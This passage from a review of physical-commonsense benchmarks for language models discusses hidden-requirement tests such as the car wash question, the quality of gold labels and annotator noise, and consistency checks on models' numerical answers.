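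*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) extended the idea to 100 questions in 20 categories. In one question, someone's internet connection is down, and the model must say whether to google the solution or phone the provider. Tang tested four Claude and four GPT models. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did worst, both at 39.7%. The eight models averaged 40% in the category closest to the car wash question, where the two GPT-4o models got every question wrong.

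Each category has only five questions, so one doubtful label can change its score a lot. One question describes a boat that needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the label is "sail" rather than "walk". But a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail, and its owner might walk over first to arrange the work. Tang had no formal human baseline, which might have shown how many people hesitate over this question.

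Tang reports ten runs of each question but also 300 responses per model, which comes to three runs per question. The category scores also fit three runs (a change of 26.7 points is 4 answers in 15). A model is more likely to be right three times out of three than ten times out of ten, so the best model's 74% of questions right on every run may make it look more reliable than it is.

### Taking the missing fact away

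A model that defaults to "drive" will get the car wash question right without using the car's location. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) detect this in *The Model Says Walk* by changing the errand. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is fine, and a model that still answers "drive" probably wasn't using the car's location in the original question.

Their first benchmark, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts. Its 142 basic questions each set a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, against an unstated requirement. Li and colleagues sampled 14 models ten times on each prompt. The models averaged 84.2% on the basic questions, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. Their average was lowest, at 61.5%, where an object has to be present, as the car does at the car wash, and between 82% and 93% for each of the other kinds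 of requirement. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest cue to 84% with the weakest.

These results are milder than the ones that circulated first. The project page for the paper's first version gave 74.6% as the best score of any model, counting a prompt only if the model got it right on all ten attempts. That score covers all 500 prompts, including some with no hidden requirement. Li and colleagues also reported there that a minimal hint raised scores by 15.3 points on average, and concluded that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it. In the revised paper they treat that comparison as flawed because the hinted versions also changed the question. The most explicit version, for example, asks how to get the car to the car wash.

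The versions without the requirement had a similar fault. Li and colleagues checked 100 of them and found that only 4 were minimal edits of the originals, so they built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 scenarios in which the edit is at most seven words or word fragments. In one scenario, the object changes from a couch to a lamp, and a person can carry only the lamp. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in both versions.

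Several rejected scenarios depended on something the writers had wrongly treated as settled. One assumed that jewellery shops don't replace watch batteries, though many do. Another assumed that household bleach doesn't work in a swimming pool, though it does.

For each model, Li and colleagues estimated how often it chose the action that the requirement calls for, such as driving to the car wash. They did this once with the requirement in force and once without it, and called the difference selectivity:

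$$S = P(\text{required action} \mid \text{requirement applies}) - P(\text{required action} \mid \text{requirement removed})$$

A model that always gives the cautious answer has a selectivity of 0, even though it gets every original question right. The last column below covers the 16 scenarios that require an object to be present.

| Model | Requirement applies (%) | Requirement removed (%) | Selectivity | Object must be present (%) |
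|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 0.88 | 96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96 | 12 | 0.84 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 0.83 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 0.82 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99 | 19 | 0.80 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 23 | 0.71 | 69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90 | 25 | 0.65 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87 | 24 | 0.64 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 0.61 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 0.41 | 28 |
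| People | 96 | 10 | 0.87 | not reported |

The 14 models in HOB were nine of the ten in this table (all but DeepSeek V4 Pro), plus GPT-5.2, Grok 4.2, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.5-27B. All ten models in the table applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was real. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score on the original questions but ranks fourth in selectivity. Some models had no trouble with objects that must be present, while GPT-5.4 was wrong on them more than half the time. The figures for people are too favorable, because the ratings behind them were also used to decide which scenarios to keep.

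Li and colleagues also used CORE-100 for a cleaner test of hints. They added a clause stating the requirement (that the couch is too heavy to carry) to one copy of each question, and an irrelevant clause of similar length (about the couch's fabric cover) to another. The relevant clause raised accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The difference was 7 points or less for the other seven models, which already scored above 90% and had little room to improve.

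Instructions to think harder helped little. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its strict HOB score by 9 points but lowered its selectivity on CORE-100 by 4 points, because the model became more cautious when caution was unnecessary.

In a third experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" in seven open models. If a model accounted for the need to bring the car, distance would make no difference. But in all seven, the preference for walking weakened gradually with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Qwen3-32B switched to driving at 2 km for the car wash and at 5 km for coffee. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, though more strongly at longer ones, mainly because it barely favoured walking even for coffee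 10 metres away.

### Switched words, reversed sizes and hidden objects

*INTUIT*, by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, also changes a few words and keeps everything else the same, including the four answer options. Its program, VIGNET, generates short stories from templates with details that can be varied. In one story, someone either drops a glass ornament or gently puts it down, and the reader has to infer what happens to it. An optional sentence states that the ornament is fragile or adds an irrelevant detail. Across people and models, stating the implicit property raised accuracy by about 5 points, and adding an irrelevant detail lowered it by about 2.

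The models also answered questions about each story. Some tested comprehension of the text, and others tested background knowledge, such as which objects are fragile. A few, such as one about the date of a character's birthday, had no answer in the story, so the right choice was "There is not enough information to know". These come closest to the drinks example, since the model has to notice that a fact is missing. They are easier, though, because a reader wouldn't expect to work out a birthday from a story about an ornament.

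Prunty and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and o3-mini on 5,760 items from 24 templates, and 147 people on a subset. On stories that needed one inference, GPT-4o was about 3 points behind people, and the other models were further behind. All four fell behind most on what objects are for and what characters intend. GPT-4o got only 59% of the background-knowledge questions right, which is strange because it did nearly as well as people on the stories. Perhaps it chose the "not enough information" option, which the stories lacked, instead of the right answers. The format of a separate knowledge check therefore needs as much care as that of the main test.

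An older way of controlling for background knowledge is to contradict it. *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context* (Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2023) uses sentences that reverse the usual sizes of objects, such as one in which a refrigerator fills a bin, and asks which object is bigger in that situation. GPT-3 was right 85.6% of the time when the sentence fitted the usual sizes and 41.5% when it reversed them. People scored about 80% on both. GPT-3's score on the reversed sentences was below the 50% expected from guessing, so it often kept to the usual sizes in spite of the text.

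GPT-3 scored 57% on reversed sentences containing "in" or "into" but 30% on those where only the verb implied the size. The experiment is now of historical interest as a measure of ability, but it shows that a high score on ordinary sentences can come from knowledge of typical sizes rather than from reading the sentence.

An object's name lets a model infer most of its unstated properties, so *AFFORDANCE 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) withholds the name. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible, such as piercing or conducting heat. In each of the 1,009 games, the model sees eight possible affordances of a hidden object and may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface before it picks one. A second model answers from a list of the object's properties. Jiang and colleagues had to make these lists more specific than everyday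 names because, for example, some spatulas have openings that let water through and others don't.

Of the 15 models Jiang and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 45.9%, and GPT-5 scored 35.5%. Five people averaged 64.2% on a sample of the games. When the researchers turned 295 of the games into multiple-choice questions that named the object, the models scored between 54.6% and 75.6%, far higher than on the same games with the name hidden.

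Recall of typical uses probably explains part of that difference, but the game also requires the separate skill of asking good questions. The models' questions did little to narrow the choice after the fifth turn. Jiang and colleagues then gave the models written rules about what various affordances require. Eight small open models gained between 4 and 15 points, which suggests they had lacked some of this knowledge or not used it. Most of the stronger models did worse with the rules, which covered only two-thirds of the correct answers and so drew the models' attention to wrong ones.

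### What a wrong answer may mean

People who agree that "walk" is the wrong answer to the car wash question still disagree about what the mistake shows. The model may lack the information that a car wash needs the car, may have that information but fail to use it, or may have interpreted the question in a way that makes walking sensible, for instance by assuming that the car is already there.

Some social media users blamed the car wash question for being unclear. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Marina Danilevsky says such puzzles test whether a model can work out what the user wants, and that a deliberately murky question invites a wrong answer. Other users thought the model should ask why the person is going. Danilevsky's colleague Chris Hay replied that constant questions would soon become annoying.

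One answer in Wunderlich's test fits the more charitable reading. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. But the usual wrong answer is to walk to save fuel, with no mention of where the car is, so it looks more like an oversight than an alternative reading.

Three additions to the test would help to separate the explanations:

| Addition | Model lacks the fact | Model has the fact but doesn't use it | Model assumed the car was already there |
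|---|---|---|---|
| Ask separately whether a car wash can clean a car that isn't there | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| Add that a car wash cleans only cars that someone brings to it | Switches to "drive" | Probably switches to "drive" | Stays with "walk" |
| Add that the car is parked at home | Stays with "walk" | May switch to "drive" | Switches to "drive" |

The separate question is the best way to check whether a model lacks the knowledge, and the general rule is the best way to check whether it read the question differently. A single hint can't distinguish these causes, because it can correct more than one kind of failure. Published studies have only partly tested these additions. Prunty and colleagues ask about background knowledge separately, and Li and colleagues state the requirement, but HOB's version with the car parked at home also changes the question.

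In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that make each request look like a calculation problem. Of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, recognising the problem and declining to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. For four of the models, Wu and colleagues then took the cases where the model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked it about the underlying fact without the task. More than 90% of the new answers were correct.

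This evidence is weaker than it seems, because those replies had already mentioned the problem. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the test on the many replies that never mentioned it, where missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation. They also selected requests that had made a model fail, so the scores do not estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. And because every request is impossible, a model that objected to everything with a plausible explanation would score well. The remedies they tested, such as telling the model to check first whether the task is feasible, also need to be tested on a matching set of possible requests to show whether they improve judgment or just make the model more suspicious.

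Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models to predict whether a hidden requirement applied. The classifiers were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers take as evidence that the models represent the requirement. This is not conclusive, because the classifiers might rely on some other regular difference between questions where the requirement applies and questions where it doesn't.

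The researchers then copied internal activity from a run on a question that stated the requirement into a run on the question that left it out. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by almost 600 and had little effect when the requirement didn't apply. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had no effect. The Qwen result shows that the model can use the fact when given it. A model that lacked the fact could do the same, so the experiment does not rule out missing knowledge.

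The same paper reports that prompts such as "list the preconditions" make models more cautious when no requirement applies, by more than 40 points on average. Li, Zhang and colleagues, who used a program to read a forced choice, found changes of only a few points for most such prompts. The results probably differ because of the grading, since Li, Krishnan and Padman had a single language model judge the answers. When Li, Zhang and colleagues told a model-based grader about the original requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in cases where the requirement no longer applied.

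Tests of newer models on the car wash question are small. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks ran it on consumer chatbots in May 2026, once per setting. With thinking switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With thinking on, all of them except GPT-5.4 passed, as did Claude Opus 4.7 in its adaptive mode. Danilevsky doubts that the viral version still works as a test, because it has spread so widely online that models have learned it. The gift card question quickly checks for this, because a model that has only memorised "drive" will get it wrong.

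## Labelling the correct answers

A benchmark score is the share of items on which a model's answer matches the gold label. If a label is wrong, a model loses the point for answering correctly and gains it for making the same mistake as the labeller. The label may come from the item's writer, a vote among annotators, a measurement, a simulation or another model, and each source is prone to different errors.

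### Authors, votes and existing text

Each PIQA label is the option that the item's writer meant to be right. A writer can be mistaken about the physics or fail to notice that the distractor would also work, and the annotators who checked the items could catch only the mistakes that an ordinary person would notice. When Bisk and colleagues read through answers marked wrong on the development items, they found that some were correct, although confirming this took a web search.

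A vote can remove correct items that need specialist knowledge, as it did in PIQA, and it can also produce wrong labels. It records what most people believe, which in everyday physics is usually but not always true. For example, many people would say that a metal spoon is colder than the wooden spoon beside it in a drawer, because it feels colder. Both are at room temperature, so a majority label on that item could easily be wrong.

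Existing text can also supply the label. HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, shows the start of a video description or how-to article and asks which of four continuations fits best. The gold label is the continuation from the original text, and an early GPT model wrote the other three. No annotator has to choose the answer, but the original may not be the only good continuation. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis et al., 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 validation items. Gemini marked the gold label as not the best answer in 1.1% of them and more than one option as correct in 8.0%. On a sample, it agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with one another. However, the prompt included the gold label, which may have made Gemini less likely to flag errors.

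Items with several good answers are common in other benchmarks too. *VarBench* (2024) lists 29 doubtful items in CommonsenseQA, a benchmark with five options per question. In one, the model must say what a fragile-looking thin film nearly is when someone uses it as intended. The gold label is "indestructible", but the distractors include "unbreakable", "undestroyable" and "durable", so even a model that understands thin films has to guess which synonym the writer preferred.

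### How much people disagree

A single gold label does not show how many people would have chosen a different answer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors used the word "noise" for variation among judgments that ought to be identical, such as the sentences that different judges give for the same crime. They recommended measuring this variation with noise audits, in which many people judge the same cases.

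In 2024, researchers ran a noise audit on two commonsense datasets. For the first, six annotators from the researchers' institutions answered 2,379 questions about a holiday abroad, a camping trip, bad weather and a dental cleaning. For the second, ComVE, 244 crowd workers judged whether short sentences such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple" were plausible. Each of the 2,000 sentences got five judgments.

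The audit separated two kinds of noise. Level noise arises because some people answer "plausible" more readily than others, whatever the sentence. Pattern noise arises because people disagree about particular sentences, such as "a dog plays volleyball". Pattern noise was much larger in both datasets. Leaving out workers who had labelled few sentences reduced the level noise but hardly changed the pattern noise, so the disagreement came mostly from the items rather than from a few careless people.

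The researchers then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each of three groups, which were based on how the five workers had voted. They scored its answers once against the workers' majority vote and once against ComVE's original labels.

| Workers' vote | Sentences in the group | ChatGPT against the majority (%) | ChatGPT against the original labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1,249 | 95 | 95 |
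| 4 to 1 | 497 | 90 | 86 |
| 3 to 2 | 254 | 70 | 76 |

The choice of labels changed ChatGPT's score by 4 points in one group and 6 in another, but in opposite directions, so the totals weighted by group size are almost the same, at 90.6% and 90.4%. Label noise therefore mattered little overall on this dataset. ChatGPT did much worse on disputed items, though, and noise could matter a lot on a benchmark with a larger share of them. The workers judged each sentence alone, whereas ComVE asks which of two sentences is more plausible, and people probably disagree less when they can compare.

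The audit also scored each person against the majority of the others. Annotators typically got more than 85% on the first dataset and crowd workers more than 90% on ComVE, so people fall several points short of a perfect score even on simple questions. The audit treats the wide margins around individual workers' scores, often 15 points from end to end, as a further sign of noise. Most of that width comes from the small number of sentences each worker judged. For someone who is right 90% of the time on 60 sentences, the usual 95% interval has a width of

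$$2 \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{60}} \approx 0.15$$

even if every label is correct.

Plausibility ratings can help show which labels are doubtful, which disagreement alone does not. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 ratings of how plausible each option was in 250 items from CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations. In 56 of the items (22.4%), the highest-rated option was not the gold label. These items more often had faults such as ambiguity or options that did not fit the question. Language models scored poorly on them, and their scores varied widely.

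The 22.4% figure is not the share of wrong labels. Each item received 20 ratings on average, spread over three or five options, so two options of similar quality could easily swap ranks by chance. An option may also look plausible by itself but lose in a direct comparison. The method is still a cheap way to find items that deserve a second look, since the ratings and a further round of full questions cost $1,052 in all.

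Neither benchmark is mainly about objects. Nor are the nine benchmarks, again including Social IQa, that Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) examined in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. Their 117 participants agreed with the published labels 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions but only 45% on whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would give 50%. Questions about irony, humour and morality leave more room for opinion than a question about whether a trash bag will hold air.

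There is some direct evidence that people agree more about the physical world. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used judgments of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people, with about 23 people per statement. Participants said whether they agreed and whether they thought most others would. If a share $d$ of them agreed with a statement, its consensus is $c = 2\,|d - 0.5|$, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Its awareness $w$ is the share who correctly predicted the majority view. The statement's score is

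$$\sqrt{c \times w}$$

For example, 86% of respondents agreed that experience is imperative to run a country and 95% expected most others to agree, which gives a score of 0.83. Statements about the physical world, such as "You are likely to find a shirt in closet", scored higher on average than statements about social life.

To see how stable these scores were, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into two random halves. The scores from the two halves correlated at only 0.60, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They then computed the same scores for 35 language models, treating a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would do so. The best models' scores correlated with people's at 0.43, and GPT-4o's at 0.13.

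This is weaker evidence against gold labels than it may appear, because the correlation concerns how close people come to unanimity, and a statement's score can change a lot without changing its label. If 9 of 11 people agree in one half and all 11 do in the other, consensus rises from 0.64 to 1, but the majority answer stays the same. Also, two-thirds of the statements were about social life, and the collection included aphorisms and lines from campaign emails. The models' low correlations are partly due to the method too, since many models gave probabilities near 0 or 1, which cannot match a 70 to 30 split among people.

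*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) describes two ways to handle disputed items, which are to discard them or to keep them and ask the model to predict how people's answers divide. It also suggests saving some of them by pairing a debatable answer with plainly wrong distractors, so that any sound model should choose the debatable one. For physical items, discarding is usually the best of these options when people disagree because the question leaves out a fact, since their answers then differ only because they pictured different situations. If they disagree because some of them have the physics wrong, it is better to look the answer up or test it.

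### What wrong labels do to a score

Wrong labels matter most when models answer nearly every item correctly. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) makes this point about a related task, identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence. The best models now get more than 90% of items right on that task.

With two options, the effect is easy to work out. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy and $e$ the share of labels that are wrong, and suppose that the model's errors have nothing to do with the labels' errors. The model gets a point when both it and the label are right, which happens in a share $a(1-e)$ of the items. It also gets a point when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong option for them to share. The measured accuracy is therefore

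$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

| True accuracy (%) | Measured with 1% wrong labels | Measured with 4% wrong labels | Measured with 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 90.0 |
| 95 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 86.0 |
| 80 | 79.4 | 77.6 | 74.0 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

If 4% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 96% and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 91.4%. The gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4.6, so the wrong labels make the ranking only slightly less clear. They distort estimates of how far a model is from perfect much more, because the 95% model appears to make errors on 8.6% of the items when it really makes them on 5%.

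Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy from the measured one:

$$a = \frac{m - e}{1 - 2e}$$

If 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 96%. If a model scores 97%, either fewer labels are wrong than people thought, or the model reproduces some of the wrong ones.

Models do sometimes reproduce wrong labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, four of which test whether a model can pick the better of several replies. On these four, most of the dedicated reward models, which rate other models' replies during training, matched about 38% of the labels that Land and Bikel suspected were wrong. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78%. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks, or that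 its developers tuned it too closely to them. If 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that matches 78% of those instead of 38% scores 1.6 points higher without judging replies any better.

Errors can also coincide when a model has not trained on the test. A model that learned from text written by people may reproduce the mistaken belief about the metal spoon that led the majority to choose the wrong label. The formula then underestimates the model's score and overestimates how much the score should be corrected.

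Labelling errors can also be more common for one answer than another. The POPE benchmark asks models whether a given object appears in a photograph, and its labels came from an older set of annotations. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the photographs and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong, compared with 1.7% of the "no" labels. Where a "yes" label is wrong, a model is scored as correct for reporting an object that is not there, which is the error POPE is meant to detect.

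Items with several good answers also lower the score a perfect model can expect. Suppose 8.0% of HellaSwag's items have two equally good options and the model picks one of the two at random. On average, it would lose 4 points on those items and about 1 more on items with wrong labels, and score about 95%.

### Labels that are numbers

The question "How much does a dog weigh?" has no single right answer, because a chihuahua may weigh 2 kg and a Great Dane 60 kg. The weight of "a dog" is a distribution, a range in which some values are more common than others. *How Large Are Lions?* (Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues, 2019) describes Distributions over Quantities, a collection of such distributions built from billions of English web pages. A program found every number with a unit, such as "30 kg" or "50 miles per hour", and recorded it with the nouns, verbs and adjectives near it. The collection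 covers ten kinds of quantity, including mass, length, speed, temperature and price.

Labels gathered this way reflect how people write. Alfalfa seems to weigh tons because people mention its weight when they harvest it. The lengths for "bat" mix those of the animal with those of baseball and cricket bats, and probably include distances that bats flew. Average temperatures for US states lean towards the extremes because people write about heatwaves more than ordinary days.

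To check the collection, Elazar and colleagues widened the median of a distribution to the powers of ten on either side and asked three raters whether that range was typical. The median speed of a car was 99.7 km/h, so the range was 10 to 100 km/h. Raters accepted 69% of the ranges overall and 61% of those for mass. The test is loose, because a range of 10 to 100 km/h includes a car moving at only 12 km/h. It is also arbitrary at the edges, because a median of 100.3 km/h would have produced a range of 100 to 1,000 km/h.

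Raters can themselves be a source of error, as the price labels showed. Indian raters accepted 58% of the price ranges, and American raters accepted 76%. All the American raters thought a suit could cost between $1,000 and $10,000, but the Indian raters thought it couldn't. A gold label for a price therefore needs to specify a country and a year as well as an object.

Comparisons have the same problem, because they also need definite objects. Elazar and colleagues re-examined the crowd labels from the 2017 verb physics research, which included questions such as whether a friend is stronger than a bed. The 2017 researchers had kept the 90% to 95% of comparisons on which a majority of annotators agreed. Elazar and colleagues asked new annotators to consider whether each comparison made sense, and discarded 59.5% of 7,322 comparisons because the objects were not comparable or the annotators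 disagreed. On the rest, the new labels matched the old ones almost perfectly.

The writer of a numerical item needs to name an object specific enough to have a typical value, and to set a tolerance at least as wide as the real variation. If healthy adult Labradors weigh between 25 and 36 kg, a label of 30 kg with a 5% tolerance would reject the weights of many ordinary Labradors. A 20% tolerance, from 24 to 36 kg, would accept them all. A full 330 ml can of cola weighs about 350 g wherever it is sold, so a 5% tolerance is more than wide enough.

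Weighing an object gives the most reliable label for its mass, but the mass of one mug is only a rough label for "a mug". Simulation has a different weakness, because a simulated object has whatever properties its designers gave it. LIBERO, a simulated kitchen and living space in which researchers test robots, gives every object a density of 100 kg per cubic metre, a tenth of the density of water. An object's mass therefore depends only on its volume, whatever its material. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) reports a mass of 16.5 g for a white mug in LIBERO. A real ceramic mug often weighs around 300 g.

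Xu nevertheless used the simulator's masses as labels for objects in LIBERO, with good reason. The aim was to test whether models that control robots register how heavy things are, and the models had trained in that simulator, where mugs weighed 16.5 g. The same number would be a bad label for a question about real mugs.

### Labels made by models

For most other properties Xu asked GPT-4.1. The study covered 200 objects from one collection of robot recordings, 88 from another and 13 from LIBERO, with twelve properties for each. For a property with a fixed set of answers, such as material, GPT-4.1 chose one. For a property with degrees, such as fragility, it compared the objects two at a time. Among 200 objects there are 19,900 pairs, and Xu asked about each pair in both orders, in case GPT-4.1 favoured whichever object came first. A Bradley–Terry model, the kind of calculation that turns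 the results of many matches into a league table, then gave each object a score $s$ such that

$$P(i \text{ ranks above } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Xu compared GPT-4.1's answers with human judgments where someone had already collected them, and with measured weights for mass.

| Property | Share of answers that matched the reference |
|---|---|
| Size | 0.97 |
| Typical sound | 0.96 |
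| Material | 0.88 |
| Mass | about 0.84 |
| Category | 0.83 |
| Fragility | 0.81 |
| Deformability | 0.79 |
| Friction, price, usual location, colour, disposability | no reference available |

The scores for the properties with degrees give equal weight to both possible answers, so guessing would score 0.50. Xu considers all the checked labels trustworthy because they reach 70% agreement, the level one of the reference datasets required among its annotators. That comparison makes GPT-4.1 look better than it should, because the dataset used the threshold to decide which items to keep, and the labels that passed could be right far more than 70% of the time. Nearly one in five fragility comparisons went against the human order. The ranking is probably more accurate than that, since each object appears in many comparisons and some of the errors cancel out.

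The labels for the unchecked properties are harder to defend. The study counts friction as one of its five physical properties, and its friction results depend entirely on GPT-4.1's labels. Reference values would be hard to produce because friction depends on both surfaces. For example, a mug slides easily on a wet tray but hardly at all on a rubber mat. The price labels, like the suit example, don't specify a country.

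Xu was testing robot models, not GPT-4.1 itself. The risk is greater when a benchmark takes its labels from the kind of model it will test. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure how closely a model resembles the labeller instead of what the model can do. The paper studies ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to test image recognition. About 12% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation labels were wrong, and test sets that other researchers had derived from it had 1.7 to 5.8 times that error rate.

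Models are more useful for finding suspect labels than for supplying correct ones. Better models are usually more likely to choose the gold label, so Land and Bikel looked for items on which they were less likely to. For each item, they fitted two curves to results from 114 models, one in which a very strong model always matches the label and one in which it never does, and flagged the item if the second fitted better. They flagged 874 of about 19,000 items. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no clear answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

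Researchers who read the flagged items found three recurring causes of labelling problems. Some labels came from a mechanical rule, such as a format check, that a worse answer could satisfy. Others were mistakes copied from an older benchmark. The rest belonged to items with no single best answer.

The check on the method also relied on models, since GPT-5.4 determined which labels were wrong using the outputs of several other models. This is reasonable for arithmetic, where strong models are seldom all wrong together, but less safe for physical commonsense. When every strong model disagrees with a label, either the label is wrong or the item has misled them all, and someone has to run a physical test, such as boiling water or dropping a cup, to find out which.

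## Asking for numbers and checking that they agree

Even a correct label on a comparison records only which of two things is larger, so a model can match every such label while its own numbers are far off. Take three balls that fall from 1, 2 and 4 metres. If we ignore air resistance, each reaches the floor after

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

seconds, where $h$ is the height in metres and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The times are 0.45, 0.64 and 0.90 seconds. Now suppose that an invented model answers 0.5, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. These numbers rank the three falls correctly, so a model that relied on them would get all three comparisons right.

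They don't follow the law, though. If the time grows as height to the power $b$, two answers are enough to find $b$:

$$b = \frac{\ln(t_2/t_1)}{\ln(h_2/h_1)}$$

Because of the square root in the formula, $b$ should be 0.5 for any two heights, and doubling the height should make the fall 1.41 times as long. The invented model's time grows by a factor of 1.6 between 1 and 2 metres, which gives an exponent of 0.68, and doubles between 2 and 4 metres, which gives 1.0. Its three answers imply gravities of 8.0, 6.3 and 3.1 metres per second squared, when all three should be the same.

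Air resistance could explain such answers if the question hadn't ruled it out. A very light ball whose speed levels off at 3 metres per second would take about 0.54, 0.88 and 1.55 seconds.

### Why the right order can hide the wrong size

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. Mineral hardness is measured on an ordinal scale, which records only rank, so any change that keeps the order preserves the information. Length and weight are measured on ratio scales, where only multiplying by a constant preserves it, as in converting inches to feet.

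Comparison questions test only the order of quantities. For any strictly increasing function $f$, $f(t_1) < f(t_2)$ exactly when $t_1 < t_2$, so a model could replace the three falling times with their squares, or with 1, 2 and 3 hours, and still pass. Asking more comparison questions doesn't fix this. Ten heights give 45 comparisons, and any set of numbers that ranks the heights correctly passes all 45.

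Some comparisons expose more errors than others. Falls from 1 metre and 1.1 metres differ by only 5% in time, so a model whose estimates scatter by 20% would often put them in the wrong order. Close pairs can therefore expose random error, but not an error that stretches every value by the same factor. Comparison with a fixed amount can expose that too. If someone asked the invented model whether the fall from 4 metres takes more than one second, its own estimate would lead it to the wrong answer. A series of such questions (more than half a second? more than three-quarters?) would eventually narrow down the model's estimate, but asking for the number is simpler.

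Real models can also get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports that three models never got the direction wrong in 60 predictions about an invented world, but took 23 of the ratios from ordinary physics.

### Checking answers against one another

Once a model gives numbers, a tester can look for errors without knowing the true values. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) describe the general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If the true answers to several questions must satisfy a known relation and the model's answers don't, at least one of the model's answers is wrong. For example, the chance that Argentina wins the World Cup can't be greater than the chance that it gets through the group stage. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They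 use it when they have no practical way to tell whether a single output is correct, according to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026).

The table below gives nine such checks for everyday physics. In it, $\hat y(q)$ is the model's numerical answer to question $q$, $A \succ B$ means the model picks $A$ as the greater, and $\approx$ means agreement within a tolerance the tester chooses.

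| Check | What should hold | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated asking | $\hat y_1(q) \approx \hat y_2(q)$ | 0.5 seconds on one run and 0.9 on the next |
| Rewording | $\hat y(q) \approx \hat y(q')$ | 0.45 seconds for "dropped from one metre", 0.7 for "let go one metre above the floor" |
| Change of units | $\hat y(q_{\text{cm}}) \approx \hat y(q_{\text{m}})$ | 0.45 seconds from 1 metre, 4.5 seconds from 100 centimetres |
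| Transitivity | $A \succ B$ and $B \succ C$ imply $A \succ C$ | The jug outweighs the mug, the mug outweighs the glass, the glass outweighs the jug |
| Comparison against estimates | $A \succ B$ exactly when $\hat y(A) > \hat y(B)$ | The jug is heavier, but the jug weighs 400 g and the mug 500 g |
| Monotonicity | $h_1 < h_2$ implies $\hat t(h_1) \le \hat t(h_2)$ | 0.9 seconds from 3 metres, 0.8 from 4 metres |
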